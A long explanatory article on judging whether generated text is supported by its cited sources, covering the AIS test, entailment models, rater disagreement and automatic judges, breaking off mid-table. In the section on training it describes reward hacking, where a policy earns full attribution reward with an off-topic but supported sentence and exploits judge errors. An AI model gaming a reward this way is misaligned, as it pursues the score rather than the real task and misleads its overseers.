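# Judging whether generated text is supported by its sources, and using entailment models to improve it

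## Faithfulness, attribution and textual entailment

In language model research, attribution means using an identified source to support a generated statement. Language models produce text from statistical patterns in their training data, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Many systems therefore show sources next to their answers so that readers can check them. Because a cited source may not support the answer, researchers at Google devised a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement passes if a reader would affirm it with the words "according to the source" in front. Human rating is slow and costs money, so researchers also automate the test, either with entailment models, which are classifiers that decide whether one text supports another, or by prompting a general language model to decide. Developers use the resulting scores to choose between outputs,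 revise drafts, select training examples and reward models in training.

### An answer and its source

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks a system for George Harrison's first solo album. The system names "Wonderwall Music", and the user asks how old Harrison was when it came out. The system answers that he was 25. Its source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph does not state his age, but it supports the answer because a reader can calculate the age from the two dates.

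Small changes to this case produce different failures. If the system adds that "Wonderwall Music" was the first solo album by any member of the Beatles, the claim may well be true, but the paragraph contains nothing about the other members' records, so a reader who follows the citation will not find the evidence. If the paragraph instead misprints Harrison's birth year as 1940, an answer of 28 would be wrong even though it follows from the source.

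Attribution also fails when a system gives the right age and cites a paragraph that supports it, but did not use that paragraph to produce the answer. The model generated "25" from its parameters, the internal numbers set by training, and attached a matching passage afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a system answering a question about the capital of Germany has two documents, one naming Berlin as the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. Citing the nightlife document is plainly a mistake, but if the system cites the other one, a reader cannot tell from the text whether the model relied on it. They call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

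In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article on Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in its input. Matching words can evidently change which source a model cites. This example does not show whether the original answer came from the article or the model's parameters.

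### Faithfulness, factuality and attribution

In everyday use, "accuracy" can mean either faithfulness or factuality. Generated text is faithful if it agrees with its given sources, whether or not they are true, and factual if it agrees with the world. In the Harrison examples, the answer of 28 is faithful but not factual, because it matches a misprint in the source. The remark about the other Beatles is not faithful to the paragraph, though it may be factual.

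Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made this distinction for automatic summaries of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but did not mention the year of the election. A model's summary correctly gave the year as 2016, but it also called him Zac Goldwin and said he was seeking to be Labour's candidate. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic when it adds material from elsewhere. They argued that correct background knowledge is welcome if it improves the summary. This is harder to defend when an answer cites a source, because the citation sends the reader to a document that doesn't contain the year.

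Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest, especially "hallucination". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness, and notes that some researchers take the source as the "fact", which makes faithfulness and factuality the same. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word, first used for text not grounded in its input, came to cover text that is wrong about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, keeps both senses and calls them faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination. Wallat and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" for a different property, which concerns what caused the text. A statement can therefore agree completely with its source while its citation is unfaithful in their sense.

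Researchers use different terms for attribution. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 75% describe the aim as citing, 62% as attributing and 13% as quoting, with some using more than one term. Attribution is the broadest term, covering any link from generated content back to a source, with or without a citation marker or a verbatim excerpt.

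Attribution is easier to check than truth, mainly because the rater already has the evidence. To check Harrison's age against the paragraph, a rater only has to read the paragraph and subtract. To check it against the world, the rater needs a birth record, or at least a way to judge which biographies to trust, and for many statements no record is available. Two raters who disagree about whether the source supports a statement can point to the same lines. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgments of factuality. They take the source as the reference and leave its quality to a separate measure, so someone still has to choose good sources.

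Even the easier task can be difficult. In another of their examples, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement concerns the theatrical editions. Raters differ in how much they know or assume, and in how strictly they read.

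### Textual entailment

To automate the check, researchers could use textual entailment, a relation between texts that the field had already defined and that a program could learn to recognize. The task is called recognizing textual entailment or natural language inference (NLI), and Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, describes the two names as often interchangeable. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides how the premise relates to the hypothesis.

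In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the usual three labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." This premise entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which might be true, though the caption doesn't mention puppies or a stick.

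Even these labels depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues handled this by having both sentences describe one scene. A generated answer and a retrieved document may concern different people, years or events, so a judge has to work out whether they match.

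For attribution, the source is the premise and the generated statement is the hypothesis. Entailment means that the source supports the statement, while contradiction and neutrality both count as failure. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, match contradiction to intrinsic errors and neutrality to extrinsic ones. Their example of a neutral error is a summary that reports seven deaths in an Italian earthquake. The article said there were no immediate reports of injuries, so another reader could fairly call the error a contradiction. The distinction between the two labels is not sharp, but this matters less when a judge only has to decide whether the source supports the statement.

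Textual entailment is looser than logical entailment, in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who set out the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it from the text, even if the inference was very probable rather than certain. One of their texts describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993 counts as entailed, even though he could in theory have survived until 1994.

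*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, makes the philosophical case for a looser definition of entailment. Logical entailment is sometimes too strict. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail that there are Algerians in France, but the inference depends on geography that the sentence does not contain. Logical entailment is also sometimes too permissive, since a contradiction implies every sentence and a list of axioms implies theorems that no ordinary reader could derive. Under Korman and colleagues' definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis expresses from what the text expresses. They add that the typical reader varies with the audience, so a text may entail something for chemists but not for the public.

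Korman and colleagues disagree with the 2005 guidelines about probability. If John bought one ticket in a raffle of a million, he almost certainly lost, but they deny that the text entails his loss, because it leaves open who won. The AIS wording supports their view, since few people would affirm "according to the source, John lost". This case is difficult for any judge that reduces support to a likelihood.

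Two more of their observations carry over to attribution. First, a reader can infer from "the moon is made of green cheese" that the moon is made of cheese without believing either sentence. Attribution likewise requires judging whether a source supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Second, additional text can cancel an entailment. A story that says the tree was happy no longer supports that claim once the next line reads "But not really." A judge that receives only an excerpt of a source can therefore reach a verdict that is wrong given the whole document.

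### How systems generate text and how developers train them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds the best matches to the language model's input. The model then generates an answer from the question and the passages. Schreieder and colleagues note that standard RAG does not provide attribution by itself, so a developer has to add a way of pointing to the retrieved documents. Other systems generate an answer first and then search for support, so their citations cannot reflect how the model produced the answer.

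The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one and appends it to the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one question can yield several different answers. Beam search keeps a small number of partial texts, such as four. It extends each with likely next tokens, ranks the extensions by the probability of the whole sequence so far, and keeps the best four. These probabilities measure how likely the text is under the model, but they don't measure whether the sources support it. A judge can score finished or partial candidates for support.

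In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns more probability to each next token of those answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this token-by-token imitation with methods that compare whole responses and also show the model what to avoid. If the example answers contain unsupported statements, fine-tuning trains the model to produce such statements too.

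Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or an automatic judge. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against the model as it was before this training.

In reinforcement learning the model in training, known as the policy, generates its own answers. A reward function gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) sets it out, has two parts:

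average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over texts that the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the text and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to texts that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and the whole term is called the KL penalty.

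Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each question and scores every answer against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If a judge gives four answers rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 give the same advantages, so a difference that may only be noise in the judge can change the policy as much as a real one. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the group contributes no learning signal apart from the KL term.

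Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It is always a risk because, according to Lambert, the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective. For example, if the reward is the share of sentences that the source supports, a policy asked for Harrison's age in 1968 could reply that George Harrison was an English musician and receive the full reward. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards such answers, but it does not fix the flaw in the reward.

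### From a human test to a training signal

These methods build on one another, starting with human raters who decide whether a source supports a statement. Raters can get this wrong by missing a date or by relying on background knowledge that other readers lack. Even when they are right, the source itself may be false. An automatic judge then approximates their judgments, and where it differs from them can depend on the length of the source, the subject or the wording.

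Using the judge during generation adds to the gap between its scores and actual support. A system that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to keep those the judge overrates, so the judge's average error can be higher on the chosen answers than overall. Training on the judge's scores also changes which answers the policy produces, so any kind of unsupported statement that the judge reliably passes can become more common with each update, while the judge's scores rise.

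## The AIS test and how people apply it

Putting "according to the source" in front of a statement works as a test only if it is clear what the statement means and who has to accept it. Rashkin and colleagues give a formal definition that specifies both, first for sentences that make sense in isolation and then for sentences that depend on a conversation.

### Statements that stand alone

A standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when someone uttered it. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is one. "He was 25 years old" is not, because the reader cannot tell who "he" is or when he was 25. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, but whether a source supports it depends on when someone says it. A source that dates his death to November 2001 supports the sentence in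 2021 but not in 2010. The AIS definition therefore applies to a pair (s, t), where s is the proposition and t is the time someone utters it.

The pair is attributable to identified sources (AIS) if two conditions hold:

1. The system supplies s together with P, a set of parts of some larger corpus K.
2. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence, reading s as uttered at time t.

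In the Harrison example, K is Wikipedia and P is one paragraph. P can also be several passages that the hearer has to combine, or entries in a database. A statement without any source fails the first condition, even if the fact is well known. In practice, a pool of real raters takes the place of the idealized generic hearer. The definition doesn't fix the level of confidence, so two evaluations can follow it and still apply different standards.

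### Sentences in a conversation

Few sentences in a real answer can be fully understood without the preceding text, so the full definition first replaces each one with its explicature, a rewritten version that keeps the same meaning when read alone. The explicature must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its context. Several paraphrases may meet this condition, and the definition treats them as equivalent.

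Some replies have no explicature, and Rashkin and colleagues call them uninterpretable. If the user asks how old Harrison was and the system answers "the band was The Beatles", a reader cannot tell which band the system means or why it mentions one. "It was 25" is also unclear, because "it" is the wrong pronoun for a person and the number could refer to anything.

A sentence in context is AIS if it meets four conditions:

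1. The system supplies a set of parts P of a corpus K.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P, [explicature]".

Suppose the system answers the question about Harrison's age with "25 years old" and cites the Wikipedia paragraph. The question supplies what is missing, so the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". This is a standalone proposition, so only the fourth condition remains to be checked. The hearer has to take "his" in "his debut solo album" as referring to Harrison, and subtract his birth year from the release year to get 25. The hearer also has to take into account that Harrison's February birthday falls before the November release, because the same subtraction would have given the wrong age for a release in January 1968. Almost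 everyone would make these inferences without noticing them, but the source states none of them.

### Two questions for each rater

Raters answer two yes/no questions and do not need the formal definitions. They first see only the output and any earlier conversation, and decide whether all of the output's information is interpretable. If they answer yes, the interface shows them the source, and they decide whether it fully supports that information. The order matters because people tend to be forgiving readers, and someone who has already seen the source can use it to work out an unclear pronoun that would confuse an ordinary user.

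For the second question, the instructions suggest trying the words "according to the document" and checking every piece of information. They also use a standard from journalism, which is whether the source's author would accept the output as a fair account of the source. Raters must ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the output answers the question. One user asked in which era the British Invasion in music took place, and the system listed bands that had led it. The raters passed this answer because the source listed the same bands.

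An output fails if any detail in it is unsupported. One source in the instructions gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, so "1904" passes but "late 1904" fails. Another answer names six basketball players as four-time winners of an award, but the source supports only two of them, so the answer receives the same "no" as "late 1904". Rashkin and colleagues rate whole outputs because supported sentences can be misleading in combination, for example when a summary puts events in the wrong order or moves a sentence so that "he" refers to someone else.

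Raters can also flag an item and skip it, which removes their judgement of it from the scores. They can do this when text is missing or garbled, when the source is too short to identify its subject, or when the source is something only an expert could follow, such as a table of reactions in the Krebs cycle. The last exclusion limits how much technical material the scores cover, and ordinary readers most need someone else to have checked the citations for that material.

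### Results on four datasets

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rated the outputs. None had a background in linguistics, and they trained on pilot rounds in which they justified every judgement in writing. Five of them rated each output, and the majority decided its rating. They rated 200 outputs from each system, along with each dataset's human-written reference answers.

The four datasets were QReCC (questions asked during a conversation), Wizard of Wikipedia (chat based on Wikipedia sentences), CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) and ToTTo (sentences describing table cells). The usual AIS score is a percentage of the interpretable outputs only. The last column below is the product of the two percentages, which gives the share of all outputs that passed both questions.

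| Output | Interpretable (%) | AIS, among interpretable (%) | Passed both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, fine-tuned small model with the document | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87 |
| QReCC, fine-tuned small model without the document | 57.8 | 25.2 | 15 |
| QReCC, small model without fine-tuning, with the document | 43.0 | 82.6 | 36 |
| QReCC, human reference | 99.0 | 87.8 | 87 |
| CNN/DailyMail, extractive system | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89 |
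| CNN/DailyMail, abstractive system | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78 |
| CNN/DailyMail, human reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 47 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, human reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 16 |
| ToTTo, human reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76 |

The QReCC comparison is the best evidence that the test measures what it should. Rashkin's team fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, with or without the source document in their input. Raters then judged all the answers against that document. The two model sizes scored about 87 and 88 with the document and 22 and 25 without it. Without fine-tuning, the small model still scored 82.6, but fewer than half of its answers were interpretable, so the AIS score alone would overstate its quality.

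In summarization, systems that copied more scored higher. An extractive system, which lifts whole sentences from the article, scored 99.4, and an abstractive system, which writes its own, scored 87.2. A high score can therefore reflect copying more than skill, and a model in training can raise its score by copying.

The reference summaries scored far lower than either system, though journalists wrote them. They were printed as highlights beside the article, and the journalists assumed readers had some background knowledge. One summary states that the football club Blackpool is bottom of its league, which the article never mentions. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the people writing replies could add their own experiences, and one answered a question about Kentucky with "my parents are from kentucky!". The best system on that dataset, a dialogue model trained with control codes to stay close to its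 source, scored 92.4. Nobody had told the human writers in either dataset to stay within the passage, so a system that imitated them perfectly would fail the test about as often as they do.

### Why raters disagree

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the attribution question, alpha ranged from 0.69 for summaries to 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia, and any two raters gave the same answer 88 to 92% of the time. Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 examples from each of two datasets as experts. Agreement between the annotators and these experts was lower, with an alpha of 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for QReCC. On whether summaries were interpretable, alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts were generally stricter than the annotators, particularly with vague text.

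Names caused many of the disagreements in QReCC. One answer said that John Mayer had founded a charity, while the relevant sentence in the source had only "mayer". The annotators accepted this, but the experts did not. Another answer named Ann Veneman where its source had only "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators rejected it. In a third case, from the instructions, the source refers to a golf tournament only as "the event", and raters are supposed to flag it. An incomplete name in the source can thus count as support, as failure or as grounds for exclusion. Rashkin's team eventually had to set rules for when a surname or an unqualified place name was enough.

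Some differences are plain mistakes. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied about 11,000 human judgements from an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Assessors sometimes overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also marked some unsupported statements as supported, probably because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. One assessor found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages.

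A second person then re-examined 537 pairs of sentences and passages on which the first assessor and a language model had disagreed. On the pairs that the first assessor had labeled from scratch, the second chose the same label only 31% of the time. Because all these pairs were disputed, that figure understates how often people agree in general. But it does show that one person's label is weak evidence when a model disagrees with it.

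Agreement statistics can also mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users of recommendation systems, annotators checked claims against evidence. When the labels were reduced to two, one pair of annotators agreed on 93.3% of claims, but their kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was only 0.20. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, recommends Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to lopsided labels. It is safest to report raw agreement alongside any corrected figure, as Rashkin's team did.

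### How much inference to allow

Under the instructions, raters should pass only what they can infer directly from the source, but inferring Harrison's age already takes a calculation. Rashkin and colleagues accept that the limit of direct inference is unclear, and argue that judges and journalists also disagree legitimately about such things. They let users of AIS decide how far an output may go beyond quotation.

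If the instructions leave the choice open, raters make it for themselves and can apply different standards. In *SimInter*, one of the three annotators marked only 24.8% of claims as supported, far fewer than the other two. This annotator turned out to want evidence in nearly the same words as the claim, while the others accepted paraphrase. A stricter instruction would have made the three more consistent, but it would also have led them to reject sound answers that need a subtraction.

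### Yes, no and partly

A yes/no label is quick to give, but a summary with one wrong month gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. Rashkin and colleagues tried a five-point scale on 200 news summaries, using new, untrained annotators. Experts had also rated 50 of these summaries. The annotators' majority rating matched the experts' on 31 of them when only the top score counted as a pass, compared with 27 under the original yes/no design, but the difference was not statistically significant. Annotators found the scale easier to use but took longer over the middle grades. The summarization systems ranked in the same order under every version of the task, so the choice of scale may matter little for comparing systems.

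The NIST evaluations use three levels: full, partial and no support. Thakur and colleagues give these the weights 1, 0.5 and 0 and compute two scores. Take an answer of three sentences, in which the first has partial support, the second has full support and the third has no citation:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.5

The original AIS protocol would fail this answer. The weights keep more information, but they give two half-supported sentences the same score as one supported sentence and one invented one, which a reader may not consider equal. Annotators also disagree about the middle level. In *SimInter*, one annotator chose "supported" and the other "partially supported" in 32% of the comparisons between two annotators.

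None of these three levels distinguishes a source that doesn't address the statement from one that contradicts it. *Where did you get that?* (2025), on summaries for analysts, adds a separate question about whether the source refutes the statement. It also includes an "unclear" label so that raters don't have to guess.

### Outputs, sentences and facts

Judging whole outputs puts long answers at a disadvantage. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being supported, a one-sentence answer would pass 95% of the time and a ten-sentence answer only about 60%. Scores for outputs of different lengths are therefore not comparable. *Verify with Caution* (2025) still uses the strict rule that a response is attributable only if all its claims are.

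Rashkin and colleagues also tested rating sentence by sentence. It took 258 seconds per summary on average instead of 204, and annotators found it harder, without any clear gain in accuracy. But the labels show which sentences have problems.

*LAQuer* (2025) judges single facts, each rewritten to stand alone, and averages the yes/no verdicts. The rewriting can add details that the cited text must then support. For example, the explicature of a sentence about "issues" may specify that they were issues before the Supreme Court. In one case from *LAQuer*, the model found evidence for the issues but not for the court. More generally, it often failed to cite text that established the document's broader theme.

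When a sentence has several citations, a rater can judge the sentence or the citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) uses a separate measure for each. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. The study's 34 annotators had passed a qualification test and took about four minutes per answer.

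*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar sequence for answers that cite timestamps. Annotators first decide whether the cited segments together support a fact, then mark which segments are necessary. They agreed on 86.1% of these judgements. The second step penalises systems that attach every available citation.

Evaluators often use a cruder method because their budgets are limited. Thakur's team had assessors check only the first passage cited for each sentence, so a claim that needed two passages could not count as fully supported. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept that restriction for the following year's evaluation, although its questions were longer and called for answers that draw on several documents.

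### Which statements need a source

The third condition of the definition rules out questions. "Have you heard that album?" has a clear explicature, but nobody can affirm "according to the source, have you heard that album?". Rashkin and colleagues suggest that raters might one day check what a question presupposes, and they leave open how to treat chat that mixes information with entertainment.

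Other sentences are declarative but make no claim that needs a source. Some restate the user's question, some reason from earlier sentences in the answer, and some only connect two parts of it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object in *CiteEval* that support-based scoring often penalises or rewards such sentences by accident. In the 2025 NIST evaluation, for example, a user had expressed interest in the societal impact of sports, listing pay, inclusion, culture and business. The answer included a sentence saying that this impact covers those four things. The cited passage was assessed as "full support", so the sentence received full credit for repeating the question.

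Xu and colleagues therefore have annotators first decide whether each sentence comes from the question, the retrieved passages, the rest of the answer or the model's own knowledge. In 1,200 answers, 87% of sentences came from the passages, and only these went on to the next steps. Annotators delete misleading citations or add missing evidence, then rate the original citations from 1 to 5. Three people annotated each answer independently. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.98 on where a sentence came from and 0.77 on the rating. One debatable rule is that unsupported facts count as the model's own knowledge, so a sentence made up entirely of such facts can drop out of the score, even though a reader might most want a source for it.

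*CiteEval* also differs from AIS by considering the quality of sources. AIS raters ignore it, so a science fiction script can fully support a statement about inertia. *CiteEval* annotators see every retrieved passage and lower the citation's rating if a physics book was available. This is closer to what a reader wants from a citation, but a low rating may mean missing evidence, redundancy or a poor source, and evaluators can tell which only from the recorded edits. AIS is better for evaluators who want to measure support alone.

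### The burden of reading

In every version of the task that Rashkin and colleagues tried, annotators complained most about reading the source. A rater can confirm a copied sentence quickly, but has to read the whole source to conclude that something is missing. The team recommended highlighting the relevant parts. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) trained small models to pick out supporting sentences. In a user study, people who saw these sentences checked answers faster and more accurately. The AIS definition already allows this, since P can be a sentence or a document, but a rater who reads only the highlights may miss a later sentence that retracts the claim.

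Experts also find it hard to check claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written reports on their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels, and after four rounds of this, accuracy reached 90.9%. The error rate does not apply to AIS, because the specialists were judging claims against the wider scientific literature, which is harder. But the same procedure could be used for AIS, because an AIS label can also come with a written reason and remain open to challenge.

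## How an automatic judge scores support

Paying people to check answers against their sources is expensive. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at about $1 for each answer and reference in one study of search engines. An automatic judge is much cheaper, but its developers have to decide in advance how to handle questions that a human rater settles while reading, such as what "he" refers to and which part of a long source matters. Their choices then apply to every answer.

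Suppose a system writes "George Harrison's first solo album was 'Wonderwall Music'. He was 25 when it came out." and cites the whole Wikipedia article on Harrison for both sentences. To score the second sentence, a typical judge splits the answer into sentences, replaces the pronouns and pairs the sentence with its source. It then divides the source into chunks, scores the sentence against each chunk and compares the best score with a threshold. Finally, it combines the results for both sentences. A mistake at any step can reverse the verdict, even if the scoring model makes no errors.

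### From an answer to a score

The sentence is the simplest unit to score. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which finds evidence for a finished text and revises the text to match, uses sentences because linguists do not agree on what counts as a single claim. But a sentence can contain several facts. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. One of the sentence's four facts is therefore wrong, and a judge that scores the whole sentence can easily miss the error.

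Splitting sentences into facts makes such errors easier to locate but requires many more comparisons. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. The MiniCheck team tested whether splitting improves balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a judge passes supported claims and how often it rejects unsupported ones. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and changed that of seven specialised checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The team advises against splitting unless it brings a clear benefit.

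Some text should not be given to the judge. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that said it had never heard of stamps, then correctly explained the word "philately". Two entailment-based judges wrongly rejected the reply, probably because the source contained nothing about what the chatbot had heard of.

The next step is to turn "He was 25 when it came out" into its explicature, which names the person and the album. *Decontextualization* (2021) trained models to rewrite sentences this way. Human evaluators accepted 67.5% of the best model's rewrites as correct, compared with 78.5% of rewrites by people. If the rewriting model takes "it" to mean a different album, the judge can score the new sentence correctly and still be wrong about the original. For RARR, Gao's team discarded rewrites whose length had changed by more than four tokens. This limits invented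 additions, but it can also exclude rewrites that replace a pronoun with a long name.

In the MiniCheck tests, restoring missing context to claims made little difference. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims in seven datasets, but its average score as a judge did not change, and the specialised checkers did no better or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that models can often guess what a pronoun refers to when the document is already about the right subject. They still expect restoring context to matter in general, particularly for finding the right documents.

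If a sentence has several sources, the judge can score it against each one separately and keep the highest score. This assumes that a single source can support the whole sentence. If one article gives Harrison's birth date and another gives the album's release date, neither article alone supports a sentence stating his age at its release, so both scores are low. Joining the articles into one premise solves this but makes the premise longer.

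Honovich's team found that the three best methods in their study all did worse when the source exceeded about 200 words. Many judges therefore split the source into chunks and keep the highest score, but this can separate evidence that is needed together. In a full article, Harrison's birth date may be in the opening paragraph and the album's date several screens below. If the two dates fall in different chunks, the judge can't calculate his age.

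The model's score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so the developer has to choose a threshold. The MiniCheck team used 0.5 for every dataset, because a developer with a new application may have no labeled examples for finding a better value. They note that most checkers' scores lie close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

Finally, averaging can hide an error. If the two sentences about Harrison score 0.98 and 0.04, their mean is 0.51, and the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5 although half of it has no support. Honovich and colleagues suggest taking the minimum instead. That would catch the error, but one mistaken low score would then fail a sound answer.

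### AutoAIS

The most widely used of these judges in research on attribution came out of the *TRUE* study. Honovich and colleagues collected 11 datasets in which people had labeled summaries, chatbot replies, factual claims and paraphrases. They converted all the labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent" and tested 12 automatic metrics on the datasets. They scored each metric by the area under its ROC curve, the probability that it scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one. As a percentage, guessing gives 50 and a perfect metric gives 100.

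The entailment model, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, averaged 81.5. It was fine-tuned on Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. A smaller T5 with the same training reached 76.8. Another method scored 80.7 by generating questions from the output, answering them from the source and comparing the answers. Simple word overlap scored 63.8. Averaging the scores of the three best methods gave 86.0, so the methods must make partly different mistakes.

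AutoAIS uses a later model from the same group. It is also based on the 11-billion-parameter T5, but it was trained on six datasets: SNLI (the photo captions of Bowman and colleagues), MultiNLI, SciTail, FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. The last two are useful because they contain pairs that differ in only a few words, which a model that relied on matching words would get wrong. VitaminC is built largely from edits to Wikipedia, with claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes. In the first sentence of one PAWS pair, Tommy Lee produced some tracks and Michael Beinhorn played drums; the second sentence swaps their roles.

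The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the source after the word "premise" and the statement after the word "hypothesis", as a single input.
2. Run the model, which training has taught to output "1" for entailed and "0" for not entailed.
3. Take the probability of "1" as the score.
4. Count the statement as supported if the score is at least 0.5.

The fourth step comes from Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, who report the share of answers that pass. In *RARR*, Gao and colleagues skip the threshold and average the scores themselves:

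attribution = average over sentences of [highest score among the evidence snippets]

If both sentences of an answer score 0.6, the RARR formula gives 0.6, while the share of sentences that pass is 100%. Two papers can therefore both report "AutoAIS" scores that are not comparable.

The results of the *TRUE* study also don't apply to AutoAIS. They are for the earlier model, and three of the study's 11 test sets (FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS) come from datasets later used to train the new one.

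### Sentence pairs and larger chunks

Early attempts to apply entailment models to summaries failed, and one model was right only 52% of the time. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to length. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. SummaC instead splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. These are the entailment probabilities for one article of four sentences and its three-sentence summary:

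| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

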